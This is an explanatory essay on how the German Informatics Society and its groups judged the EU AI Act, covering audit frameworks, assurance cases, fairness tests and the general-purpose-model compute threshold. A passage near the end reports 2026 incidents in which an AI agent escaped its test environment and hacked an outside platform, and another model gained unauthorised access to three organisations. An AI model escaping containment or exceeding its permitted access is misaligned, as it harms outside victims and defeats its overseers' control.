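# The Gesellschaft für Informatik on the EU AI Act

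## Who speaks for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, and what law was it judging?

The Gesellschaft für Informatik e.V. (GI), or German Informatics Society, is the professional association of computer scientists in Germany. It dates from 1969 and has its registered office in Bonn. According to GI's *We are shaping the digital future with our network*, it has more than 17,000 individual and 250 corporate members, making it the largest society of its kind in the German-speaking world.

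The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems that companies and public bodies sell or use in the EU. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Between those dates, several parts of GI published views on it, not all with the same authority.

### The society and its voices

Under the bylaws of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2020), the members elect a president for two years and three vice-presidents. These four and one or two delegates form the board, which runs the society. A larger council, the Präsidium, decides on policy. It consists of the president and vice-presidents, twelve people whom the members elect directly, and the spokespersons of GI's expert and regional groups.

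The Gesellschaft für Informatik does its technical work in 14 sections (Fachbereiche). According to its introduction for students, these contain more than 150 specialist groups. The section for artificial intelligence is the Fachbereich Künstliche Intelligenz (FBKI). In February 2024 the Präsidium confirmed Ralf Möller of the University of Lübeck as the section's spokesperson.

The bylaws give the Präsidium the power to adopt GI's recommendations and statements on technical, professional and social matters. A resolution needs the votes of more than half of all the Präsidium's voting members, not just of those present. The Präsidium can also vote by circular between meetings, or hand a decision to the board when a deadline is close. A paper adopted in any of these ways counts as GI's own position.

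A position paper from a section of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) commits that section, and it becomes a GI recommendation only if the Präsidium votes for it. The GI's *Prozess zur Verabschiedung von GI-Empfehlungen*, which the Präsidium approved in January 2026, sets out the steps. A section typically discusses its draft for up to two years, then submits it about eight weeks before a Präsidium meeting. The members have four weeks to comment or register a serious reservation, and a single serious reservation can lead to a substantial rewrite. At the meeting, only editorial changes are still possible before the vote.

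A project paper is even further from being an official GI position. GI can run a project, as it did with ExamAI on the testing and auditing of AI systems, without the Präsidium ever voting on what the team writes, and the bylaws contain no separate procedure for such papers. These distinctions concern whom a paper binds and don't rank the papers by expertise. FBKI's members presumably know more about machine learning than the average member of the Präsidium does.

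GI's known statements on the AI Act are these:

- **From 2021:** papers by the ExamAI project team on the Commission's proposal.
- **1 August 2024:** a position paper by FBKI on generative AI and the Act, which argues that regulation should start from the social context in which people use a system. The section announced it in the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *AI Section (FBKI) publishes statement on generative AI and the AI Act*.
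- **On the same occasion:** a GI press release that refers to further position papers by other GI groups. FBKI's announcement mentions the release but names neither the groups nor their papers.

No statement by the president, the board or the Präsidium is on that list. Web searches find none from 2021 or from 2023, when Parliament, Council and Commission settled the text in trilogue negotiations. GI's published lists of Präsidium decisions for January and June 2023, February and June 2024, January and June 2025, and January and June 2026 contain no resolution that names the Act. In June 2025 the Präsidium sent recommendations from the section RVI, which deals with legal and administrative informatics, to a vote by circular. The list does not give their subject, so they may concern the Act.

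The lists evidently do not cover every statement GI issues. In August 2023 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2023) commented in its own name on a German draft law to protect critical infrastructure, which the interior ministry had sent out on 27 July, but neither the June 2023 list nor the February 2024 list mentions that comment. No lists for 2021 or 2022 were found, and an interview or press release from 2025 or 2026 could have been missed. The evidence therefore shows only that nothing was found, rather than that nothing exists. The critical-infrastructure comment does show that GI can choose to take positions on draft laws as a society. GI has been in the parliamentary lobby register since 14 February 2022, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

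### Two definitions of AI

ExamAI wrote about the draft of 2021 and FBKI about the adopted Act of 2024. The two texts differ from the first definition onwards.

The Europäische Kommission (2021) published the proposal in German as *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*. It defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from Annex I and could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Annex I listed machine learning, but also logic-based methods and statistical methods in general. The legal scholars Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann pointed out in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung* that this definition covered software that computer scientists would probably not call AI. The Commission could also extend the list later on its own authority.

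Article 3(1) of the adopted Act defines an AI system without a list, as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, so no human needs to have spelled them out. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

Whether software counts as AI now depends on whether it "infers", and no longer on a list of techniques. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German employers' federation BDA interprets this as excluding payroll software that only processes data but including Microsoft's Copilot, even where the customer's data do not feed further training. The new wording avoids the odd result that any statistical program might count as AI, but people can still dispute what "infers" covers, and BDA expects guidelines and courts to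 settle that.

The Act also distinguishes AI systems from AI models (MMKH 2025, slides on the Act and research). A model is the trained component, and a system is what a person uses, such as a chatbot built around a model. The risk levels apply to systems, and general-purpose models have their own chapter.

### Risk levels and the two routes into the high-risk class

The Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights:

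- **Unacceptable risk:** Article 5 bans the practice. Examples are manipulative systems, social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools, though medical and safety uses of emotion recognition remain legal.
- **High risk:** the system is legal if it meets a long set of requirements.
- **Limited risk:** Article 50 demands transparency. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
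- **Minimal risk:** no duties attach to the risk class. Spam filters belong here, as does the large majority of AI systems in use.

Most of the law concerns the second level, high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under existing EU legislation, as some machinery and toys do. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because of what it does, regardless of the technique behind it.

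Annex numbers in the older papers can mislead readers because the numbering changed between the 2021 draft and the adopted Act. The draft listed AI techniques in Annex I and product laws in Annex II. The adopted Act drops the list of techniques and puts the product laws in Annex I.

The legislators also added an exemption that the draft did not have. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares a human assessment. BDA gives the example of a tool that finds duplicate job applications. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. The exemption does not apply to systems that build profiles of individuals.

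### Who checks a high-risk system

A high-risk system needs risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2021 draft required training data to be complete and free of errors. The adopted version requires this only "to the best extent possible", in recognition that no large dataset meets the stricter test.

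Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale or use, that the system meets these requirements. It takes two forms. In internal control, the provider examines its own quality management and documentation without outside involvement. In the other form, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority, examines them.

Article 43 of the adopted Act, much like the draft, assigns internal control rather than outside inspection to every high-risk use listed in Annex III except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider who follows them can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover.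 AI in regulated products goes through whatever assessment the product law prescribes, with the AI Act's requirements added.

Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann expected this design to leave considerable gaps in enforcement, because self-regulation is only as good as the controls around it and the draft's controls seemed weak to them for such complex systems. The final text kept the division of labour they had criticised in the draft. That division also makes precise standards important, because they are the main safeguard against a provider's assessment of its own system becoming a formality.

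### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for models that can do many tasks. It classified systems by intended purpose, and a large language model has no single purpose. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces how the legislators filled the gap in stages. Under the French presidency, the EU Council attached certain obligations to general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk obligations. In June 2023 Parliament introduced the term "foundation model" and proposed duties for these models regardless of risk category.

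The adopted Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities which define this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps, in total. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a fragment of text. A model with 400 billion parameters would then cross the line after a little over 4 trillion tokens:

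6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing such risks. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure their models against theft and attack.

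The threshold measures an input to training. It is easy to check but gives little information about how people use the model, so critics who wanted the law to focus on use objected to it. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, but BDA notes that the high-risk rules apply if a personnel department uses Google's Gemini to sort applications.

### What the Act leaves to researchers

Many of the society's members are academics, so the Act's scope matters to it as much as its content. The 2021 proposal had no general exemption for research, but Article 2 of the adopted Act contains two.

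Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, that are specifically developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. This second exemption applies to companies as well as universities, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

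Both exemptions depend on the activity, so a university is not exempt as an institution. If it buys a system to rank applicants for a degree course, it is using AI for access to education, which is on the Annex III list, and the research exemption does not apply. It is harder to tell whether an exemption applies when, for instance, a research group releases a model publicly and others start to build products on it.

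### The state of the law in 2026

The Act applies in steps. An amending regulation, the "digital omnibus" on AI, moved the most important one. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the EU Council had already promised its approval in May. By August BDA was describing the changes as law and gave this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
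| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | In principle the rest of the Act, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems under Annex III |

The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the omnibus gave providers and users of these systems sixteen more months. For AI in regulated products, the original date was 2 August 2027, and the Commission had proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

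The Rat der Europäischen Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay in its preamble. The technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. Without the standards, providers would have had to assess themselves against requirements that nobody had yet put into technical terms.

The omnibus also changed some of the Act's substantive rules. It narrowed the criteria under which AI in products is classed as high-risk. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so AI that merely makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level. More providers and users of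 AI may process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities, as the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, noted in its comment on the ministry's draft of an implementing law. That draft makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the central enforcement authority. The federal cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026).

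On 10 August 2026, BDA was still telling employers that Germany had not yet designated authorities or settled the procedure for fines. The Act provides for penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but German companies did not yet face sanctions for breaking its rules. BDA warned that they could already be liable for damages if a breach caused actual harm.

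## How did GI's testing project respond to the 2021 proposal?

GI led ExamAI, a project on AI at work, from March 2020 to November 2021, so the Commission's proposal arrived about two-thirds of the way through. According to GI's project page, the team examined the proposal in the project's final stage, particularly the legal requirements it would place on developers and users. The team published a working paper on this, *KI-Regulierung made in Europe*. Two technical papers from 2021, one on standards and one on audits, also comment on the proposal. According to both, AI at work needs rules, but nobody could yet say how to check whether a system complied.

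### Factories and personnel departments

The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs funded ExamAI. In *Vorstellung des Projekts „KI Testing & Auditing“*, Marc Hauer and Nikolas Becker list GI's partners as the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, Saarland University, the software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Hauer worked in Kaiserslautern and Becker at GI. An ExamAI author may therefore have had no tie to GI beyond the project, and the opinions below are those of the people who signed each paper.

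The team built its work around eleven use cases, which Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, set out. Four come from factories. In one, a collaborative robot ("cobot") injures a worker's eye, and in another a driverless transport vehicle hits someone. The other seven concern personnel management:

- recommendations on job platforms
- personality assessment from CVs or videos
- background checks
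- a chatbot for staff questions
- matching employees to internal vacancies
- predicting who is likely to resign
- assigning work to gig workers

These two fields happen to match the two routes into the high-risk class, product law and Annex III. Becker and colleagues noted that the Commission's proposals classed safety-critical AI in cobots and transport vehicles as high-risk. Waltl and Becker, in *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt*, expected the same for a considerable share of the personnel cases, and neither paper objects to the classification.

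The expectation about personnel tools held up. In the BIHK's *Checkliste KI im Personalbereich* (2025), the Bavarian chambers of commerce tell employers that recruiting, applicant management and performance evaluation count as high-risk. Among the seven cases, a chatbot that only answers questions about holiday entitlement is not on the Annex III list. A video tool that infers applicants' emotions falls under the adopted Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which is stricter than Waltl and Becker foresaw for this tool.

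The draft's definition of AI started from a list of techniques, while ExamAI's started from what a machine can do. A German ExamAI paper on the website of interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung) adopts Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition, that AI is the science of making machines do things a human would need intelligence to do. This is good enough for a research project but would be hard to apply in court, because people disagree about which tasks need intelligence. In practice, the team concentrated on machine learning.

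Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann complained that the draft's definition was too wide, but neither technical paper does. Waltl and Becker count both rule-based and statistical methods among the algorithms that matter for AI, which makes their scope about as broad as Annex I. One of their examples suggests why they might want a broad scope. A personnel chatbot keeps pointing employees to the wrong document because the rule-based decision tree that matches questions to answers is incomplete. Its neural network interprets the questions correctly, so an auditor who looked only at the machine-learning part would have missed the fault.

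### Who checks, and against what?

Becker and colleagues explain that under the Commission's parallel proposal for a machinery regulation, a notified body had to test any AI component that performed a safety function. Manufacturers could no longer check such components themselves, at least for the time being, because the Commission thought the risk particularly high while experience with the technology was limited. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 kept outside assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. For personnel tools, by contrast, the provider's internal control was enough.

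Waltl and Becker give reasons to be uneasy about internal control, although they do not apply them to the draft. They distinguish an external audit by an outside organisation, an internal audit by an independent unit such as the company's own auditors, and a self-assessment by the unit that developed the system. Self-assessment is cheap, keeps trade secrets inside the company and makes developers think about awkward questions early. But the developers have a conflict of interest, outsiders never see the results, and it is less credible than an external audit. Internal control under the draft could amount to little more than self-assessment, and it left the job applicant without the outside examiner that the factory worker got.

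Either kind of examiner needs criteria, and Becker and colleagues looked for them in existing technical standards. They concluded that these standards gave manufacturers no clear instructions for using AI safely, without discrimination or even lawfully in either field. The standards also contained too little guidance on how to test such systems.

For machines, the difficulty was that engineers had written the many existing standards for conventional software. The list of harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive had 529 entries. Many of them are based on IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working reliably. It sorts safety functions into four integrity levels by the severity and probability of harm, and does not account for systems that learn. A 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI addressed AI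 in machines, but for safety-critical functions it only referred readers to classic safeguards such as light barriers.

Becker and colleagues thought it hopeless to revise the 421 machine-specific standards quickly. The 104 standards that each cover one safety aspect or device across many machines seemed more manageable to them. They called a more radical option "as promising as it is controversial": accepting an AI safety function on statistical evidence that it fails rarely enough. That change would have to start with IEC 61508.

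Personnel management had hardly any existing standards to revise. A German specification for video-based selection, DIN SPEC 91426, calls for trained staff to check the material for bias, and several international projects on bias had begun. The general standards for software testing gave too little weight to fairness, non-discrimination and data protection, and Becker and colleagues wanted these added as test criteria.

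Waltl and Becker found that the draft Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 8 to 15, left a lot of room for interpretation and that much research would be needed before anyone could implement them. They saw this as a general problem, because legal norms rarely translate into unambiguous test criteria and one legal requirement seldom corresponds to one technical requirement.

The project team seems to have had mixed views on vague wording. Their discussion of the draft defends open wording if legislators use it deliberately and label it clearly, because it leaves room for innovation and for justice in individual cases. Their conclusions warn that unclear rules are expensive, provoke disputes and protect society poorly. The two views are compatible if the law stays general and standards supply the detail. This was roughly the Commission's plan, but the standards did not yet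 exist in 2021.

### Five levels of an audit

Waltl and Becker's own contribution was a framework for deciding where an auditor should look. It divides an AI system into five levels, here with a question for each that an auditor might put about a tool for screening CVs:

| Level | What belongs to it | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Stakeholders, requirements, documentation | Who commissioned the tool, and does any requirement conflict with discrimination law? |
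| 2. Life cycle | Governance, development, operation | Who notices if its quality drops after an update? |
| 3. Decision-making system | Algorithms, data, infrastructure | How did the developers check that the training data are representative? |
| 4. Decision structure | Accuracy, interpretability and robustness of the trained model | How often does it misjudge CVs in a new language? |
| 5. Individual decision | Input, output, metadata | Can anyone reconstruct why it rejected this applicant? |

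Separating levels 3 and 4 makes sense because neither the algorithm nor the data alone determines how a trained model behaves. An auditor who has inspected both still has to test the model.

Discrimination law shows how the levels work together. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act prohibits disadvantaging people because of characteristics such as sex. An auditor can spot a breach at level 5 by examining decisions, but the cause may be skewed training data at level 3 or a badly chosen requirement at level 1. To prevent a breach before the tool goes into use, developers have to set requirements at every level. Waltl and Becker therefore advised legislators never to regulate components such as data or algorithms in isolation.

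Waltl and Becker then looked at the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group presented in July 2020 after a trial with more than 350 participants. ALTAI follows the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability. The basic structure of the draft Act's requirements for high-risk systems comes from these seven. Users of the web version answer "yes", "to some extent", "no" or "don't know", sometimes with a written explanation, and receive a chart of strengths and weaknesses. Waltl and Becker show the chart for a fictitious system.

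GI's testing project considered ALTAI a successful contribution, free to use and general enough for any AI system. But this generality was also a weakness, because the questions do not fit particular domains. A personnel department, for example, would need its own version. The questions also rarely address technical properties. In terms of the framework, ALTAI covers principles but seldom the algorithm or the trained model. It was also unclear who should fill it in and at what stage of a system's life.

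Waltl and Becker admit that the framework has weaknesses. They developed it from the scientific literature, and it rests on many assumptions that nobody had yet tested in practice. They wanted companies to try it on real systems, against criteria that all participants had agreed on beforehand. Its questions are also open-ended. For example, the framework includes the question "Which accuracy did the model achieve?" but does not specify what accuracy is good enough.

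### Acceptance tests and assurance cases

Acceptance tests and assurance cases are two methods for determining what is good enough. The ExamAI team worked on assurance cases for safety-critical AI components, and an employer could apply either method to a hiring tool.

Acceptance tests are common in ordinary software contracts. Before development starts, the customer and the developer agree on what the system must achieve, how they will measure it, and which result counts as a pass. Once the developer has built the system, the customer runs the test, ideally on data the developer has not seen, and accepts or rejects the product. Agreeing on the criterion first prevents the developer from later choosing the most flattering of the many measures of quality.

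Article 9 of the draft Act already contained a similar requirement. Providers had to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and the adopted Act keeps that duty. However, providers choose the metrics themselves and do not need anyone else's agreement.

Take an invented hiring tool as an illustration. An employer and a developer agree that the rate at which the tool invites women to interview, divided by the rate for men, must be at least 0.8. American authorities have long used this ratio as a rule of thumb, but the AI Act does not prescribe it. In the test, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool invites 30 of the men and 21 of the women:

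(21 / 100) ÷ (30 / 100) = 0.70

The tool fails. With 24 women invited it would have reached exactly 0.8 and passed.

A pass would still leave a lot unproved. The developer could pass by adding three women at random, whether or not they were suited to the job, or by reducing the number of men to 26, which gives a ratio of 0.81 without helping a single woman. The tool might also treat older women badly even if it treats women in general acceptably. It might reject an applicant because she is a woman, which would be unlawful whatever the overall ratio.

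In a test this small, chance can also affect the result. Even if the tool invited both sexes at the same underlying rate, a gap of nine or more invitations would appear in about one test in six. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the tool is biased, and a narrow pass would do little to show that it is fair.

Larger samples would fix only the last of these defects. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) argues more broadly that fairness depends on context and that a single rule or equation mostly fails to capture it. Passing the test also does not show that the tool is fairer than the recruiter it replaces. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* and found that question still unanswered.

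Waltl and Becker identify a deeper difficulty, which computer scientists call the oracle problem. A test compares what a system does with what it should do, but in personnel decisions there is often no agreed correct result. Two experienced recruiters can disagree about the same CV. The parties can agree on a ratio because they don't have to agree on which decisions are correct, but for the same reason the ratio is a weak measure of the quality of the decisions.

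An assurance case is an attempt to deal with such gaps openly. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. For the invented tool, the main claim might be that it does not disadvantage women when it shortlists engineers at this company. Several narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence:

- The training data include enough successful female engineers (an audit of the data).
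- The invitation ratio is at least 0.8 (the acceptance test).
- Equally suitable men and women have similar chances of an invitation (a comparison with recruiters who rate CVs without knowing the applicant's sex).
- The company will notice if any of this changes (a monitoring plan).

The argument must also include the reasons these claims are sufficient together and the assumptions behind it, for example that future applicants will resemble those in the test. A critic can then challenge a specific step. The acceptance test becomes one piece of evidence among several.

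Assurance cases come from safety engineering. KAN (2022), the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, values their flexibility, because the argument can address the particular application and technology. The company can also monitor the assumptions in operation and correct the case if one fails. But a well-structured argument does not establish how much safety is enough. KAN criticises AMLAS on this point, because the method describes generic steps for arguing that a machine-learning system is safe without defining "sufficiently safe". ExamAI's proposal for testing AI systems uses two independent lines of argument, which at least means that an error in one does not necessarily invalidate the other.

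The gap is even wider for personnel decisions, because what counts as "sufficiently fair" is more disputed than what counts as "sufficiently safe". Assurance cases also take expertise to write and review. A provider under internal control would both write and judge its own case, and it has a strong incentive to find the argument convincing.

### What became of the demands

Waltl and Becker end their paper with a list of remaining tasks for politicians, industry and researchers: practical trials of the audit framework and its continued development, more training, clear rules that fit with the work on standards, international exchange, and more research. They also thought regulatory sandboxes could become very important. The adopted Act moved some way towards these demands, but there is no evidence that ExamAI caused any of the changes, and many other organisations were asking for similar things.

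The legislation went furthest on experiments. The April 2021 draft already allowed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The adopted Act requires every member state to have at least one, and the 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2026. The Act also permits tests of Annex III systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the Hessian digital ministry ran a pilot, which ZEVEDI studied in *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026). A pilot falls short of the routine trials on real systems that Waltl and Becker's framework requires.

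Under the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omnibus weakened the general duty to promote AI literacy. Waltl and Becker wanted to go further, including with new degree courses and training for staff in companies and public authorities. The Act does not provide for degree courses, and the EU has little power over what universities teach.

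The result looks poorest on legal certainty. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it, especially when deciding whether a system was high-risk, what to document and who in the supply chain was responsible. The sample is small, and the German AI Association supported the study, so it can't show how common these difficulties are, but they resemble what Waltl and Becker predicted from the draft. Hacker and colleagues also propose a separate EU instrument for AI in employment, which would address the complaint that general rules fit personnel management badly.

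Several standards projects that Becker and colleagues had listed as unfinished have since produced documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems in 2023 and a technical report on functional safety and AI in 2024. But an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with EU law. That requires a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

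The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft standard, which covered quality management, began in October 2025. Hacker and colleagues still described progress as slow that November, and interviewees expected notified bodies to run short of capacity. In 2026 the Council of the EU cited the delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

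Even a complete set of standards might not settle whether 0.8 is an acceptable ratio for a particular job in the hiring example. A standard can prescribe how to measure bias, document the result and monitor it in use, but someone must still decide how much inequality to tolerate. Waltl and Becker had already warned that computer science cannot answer such questions alone.

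## What did GI's AI section say about general-purpose models and the adopted law?

ExamAI mostly accepted the Commission's categories and asked how anyone could test systems against them. In its August 2024 position paper on generative AI, FBKI argued that regulators should instead start by analysing how people and AI interact.

### The social mechanism

According to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's announcement of the paper, FBKI sees AI research as the study and design of interaction between humans and agents, algorithmic systems that act on people's behalf. FBKI calls this interaction a social mechanism. It says researchers must examine the mechanism systematically to assess risks and prevent unwanted effects on people, and must prove what properties the mechanism and its agents have. FBKI therefore argues that regulation must also build on the concept of a social mechanism.

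Ralf Möller, the section's spokesperson, concluded that regulators should analyse and evaluate the social context in which people use a system. He thought that limiting the technology's performance, or regulating by a system's architecture, was "neither expedient nor possible across the board".

*Zum Selbstverständnis der Wissenschaft der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, an undated and unsigned essay on a University of Hamburg server, gives some of the background. Möller probably wrote it, but it is not a GI paper. It uses the term "social mechanism" and proposes renaming the field "Intellektik", which his Universität Hamburg page, *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. habil. Ralf Möller*, lists among his research interests.

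The essay defines a mechanism as a system of agents, and for technical purposes a human can count as one of them. It refers to algorithmic mechanism design, in which researchers look for rules under which each agent does best by behaving as the designer wants. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth €100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is €80, an honest bid of €100 wins and leaves a gain of €20, and a higher bid would gain no more. If the highest rival bid is €120, the bidder can win only by bidding above €120, and would then lose €20. An honest bid is the best choice in both cases, and the designer can prove this without knowing whether the bidders are people or software.

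This helps to explain Möller's objection to regulating by architecture. According to the essay, intelligence can be observed only from the outside, in behaviour, and even GPT-4 runs on classical computer science techniques. Classifying a method as an "AI method" therefore yields little insight.

Taken literally, the objection applies more to the 2021 draft than to the adopted Act. The draft's list of techniques made how a system was built a criterion, and the legislators dropped it. The adopted Act does not cap performance either. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations triggers duties, and a provider that fulfils them may build a more powerful model. FBKI's announcement does not mention the threshold, but the same reasoning applies to it, because training compute describes the technology, not its use.

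### Menus and exams

A restaurant owner might use a language model to translate menus. Most mistakes would be harmless. A missing allergen would be serious, but the kitchen staff know what is in the dish and can catch the error. If a school uses the same model, unchanged, to grade exams, a wrong mark can keep a pupil out of university, and a tired teacher with ninety scripts may confirm whatever mark the model suggests. Pupils may also start writing in whatever style gets higher marks from the model. An inspector who examined only the model would miss most of these problems.

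The Act already separates the two cases, since Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes but not menu translation. Under Article 25, whoever turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and that could be the school itself. In *KI-Textgeneratoren als soziotechnisches Phänomen*, Jahnel and Heil also consider the context of use crucial for a realistic assessment of AI text generators, and they found this idea reflected in the draft Act's risk-based approach. The Act partly provides what FBKI was asking for, but outside its chapter on general-purpose models.

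The social mechanism is a finer concept than the Act's "intended purpose", though. A teacher who marks a script before looking at the model's mark is in a different position from one who sees the model's mark first, even though both use the model for grading. The exemption in Article 6(3) reflects some of this difference, and the Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies.

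Research on human-computer interaction supports FBKI here. According to *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), the Act's requirements for human oversight, safety and transparency involve human perception, and assessors may interpret them in different ways. For example, a screen can display the model's uncertainty about a mark without teachers noticing.

FBKI's announcement does not explain how a regulator would carry out the analysis. A general-purpose model may be used in thousands of settings, and someone would have to study each one or decide which are alike. Annex III solves this problem crudely, by listing settings that legislators judged in advance to be dangerous.

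Proof is even harder, because the auction result depends on fixed rules and on bidders who know what the painting is worth to them, and a classroom has neither. Möller has still kept to the aim. *AI is more than just ChatGPT* (Müller, 2026), an interview with him for GI at the IJCAI-ECAI conference, includes a discussion of why formal guarantees matter.

### What a rule about use cannot reach

One good reason to put some duties on the maker of a model is that it holds information nobody else has. The company that builds the exam grader can test how the model marks essays by pupils who learned German late, but it can't find out by itself whether last year's exam papers were in the training data, or which weaknesses the maker found but did not fix. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, widen these information gaps between the maker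 of a model, the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so the duties on model makers may matter more for them.

The maker, in turn, does not know whether teachers look at the model's mark before or after forming their own opinion, so its documentation can contribute to the analysis FBKI wants but can't replace it.

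A flaw in one model can also spread to many products. Catelijne Muller of the organisation ALLAI called this the problem of homogeneity in a statement to the Bundestag in May 2023. If fewer and fewer models shape more and more decisions, biases and errors can grow and become entrenched across society.

In a hypothetical case, twenty school authorities each use a grading model that has a 5% chance of having a flaw that makes it mark down a certain style of writing. If the models are independent, on average one authority has the flaw (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the chance that all twenty have it is about 1 in 10^26. If all twenty use the same model, the average is still one, but the chance that they all have the flaw is 5%. A pupil who moves to another district would then be marked down there too, and comparing the authorities' results would not reveal the flaw.

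FBKI could fairly reply that homogeneity is itself a social fact, because it depends on how many people use a model, and inspecting the model doesn't show that. But the remedy still has to apply to the maker, since twenty authorities can't each repair a model they don't control.

The hardest cases for FBKI are abilities that are dangerous whatever the intended use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The victims were not using these systems, and studying how customers interact with the finished product would have come too late to protect them.

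The essay defines a mechanism broadly enough that the social mechanism could include a laboratory, its agents and every computer they can reach. But the analysis would then have to establish what the model can do, which would make it an evaluation of the model, much like the one the Act requires for models with systemic risk. Möller's case against capping performance may still hold, but his case for starting from the context of use is weaker for the laboratory than for the classroom.

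### How good a measure is training compute?

A duty on the model does not have to depend on computation. Legislators chose the threshold of 10^25 operations for two reasons. A provider can calculate the figure before release, and in 2023 the most capable models were also those trained with the most computation, though this second reason has since become weaker.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put this gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a model that needed 10^25 operations when the Act came into force would have had an equal two years later for

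10^25 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

operations, far below the threshold. The estimate is an average and will not fit every ability, but even a threefold annual gain would have taken such a model below the line by a factor of nine.

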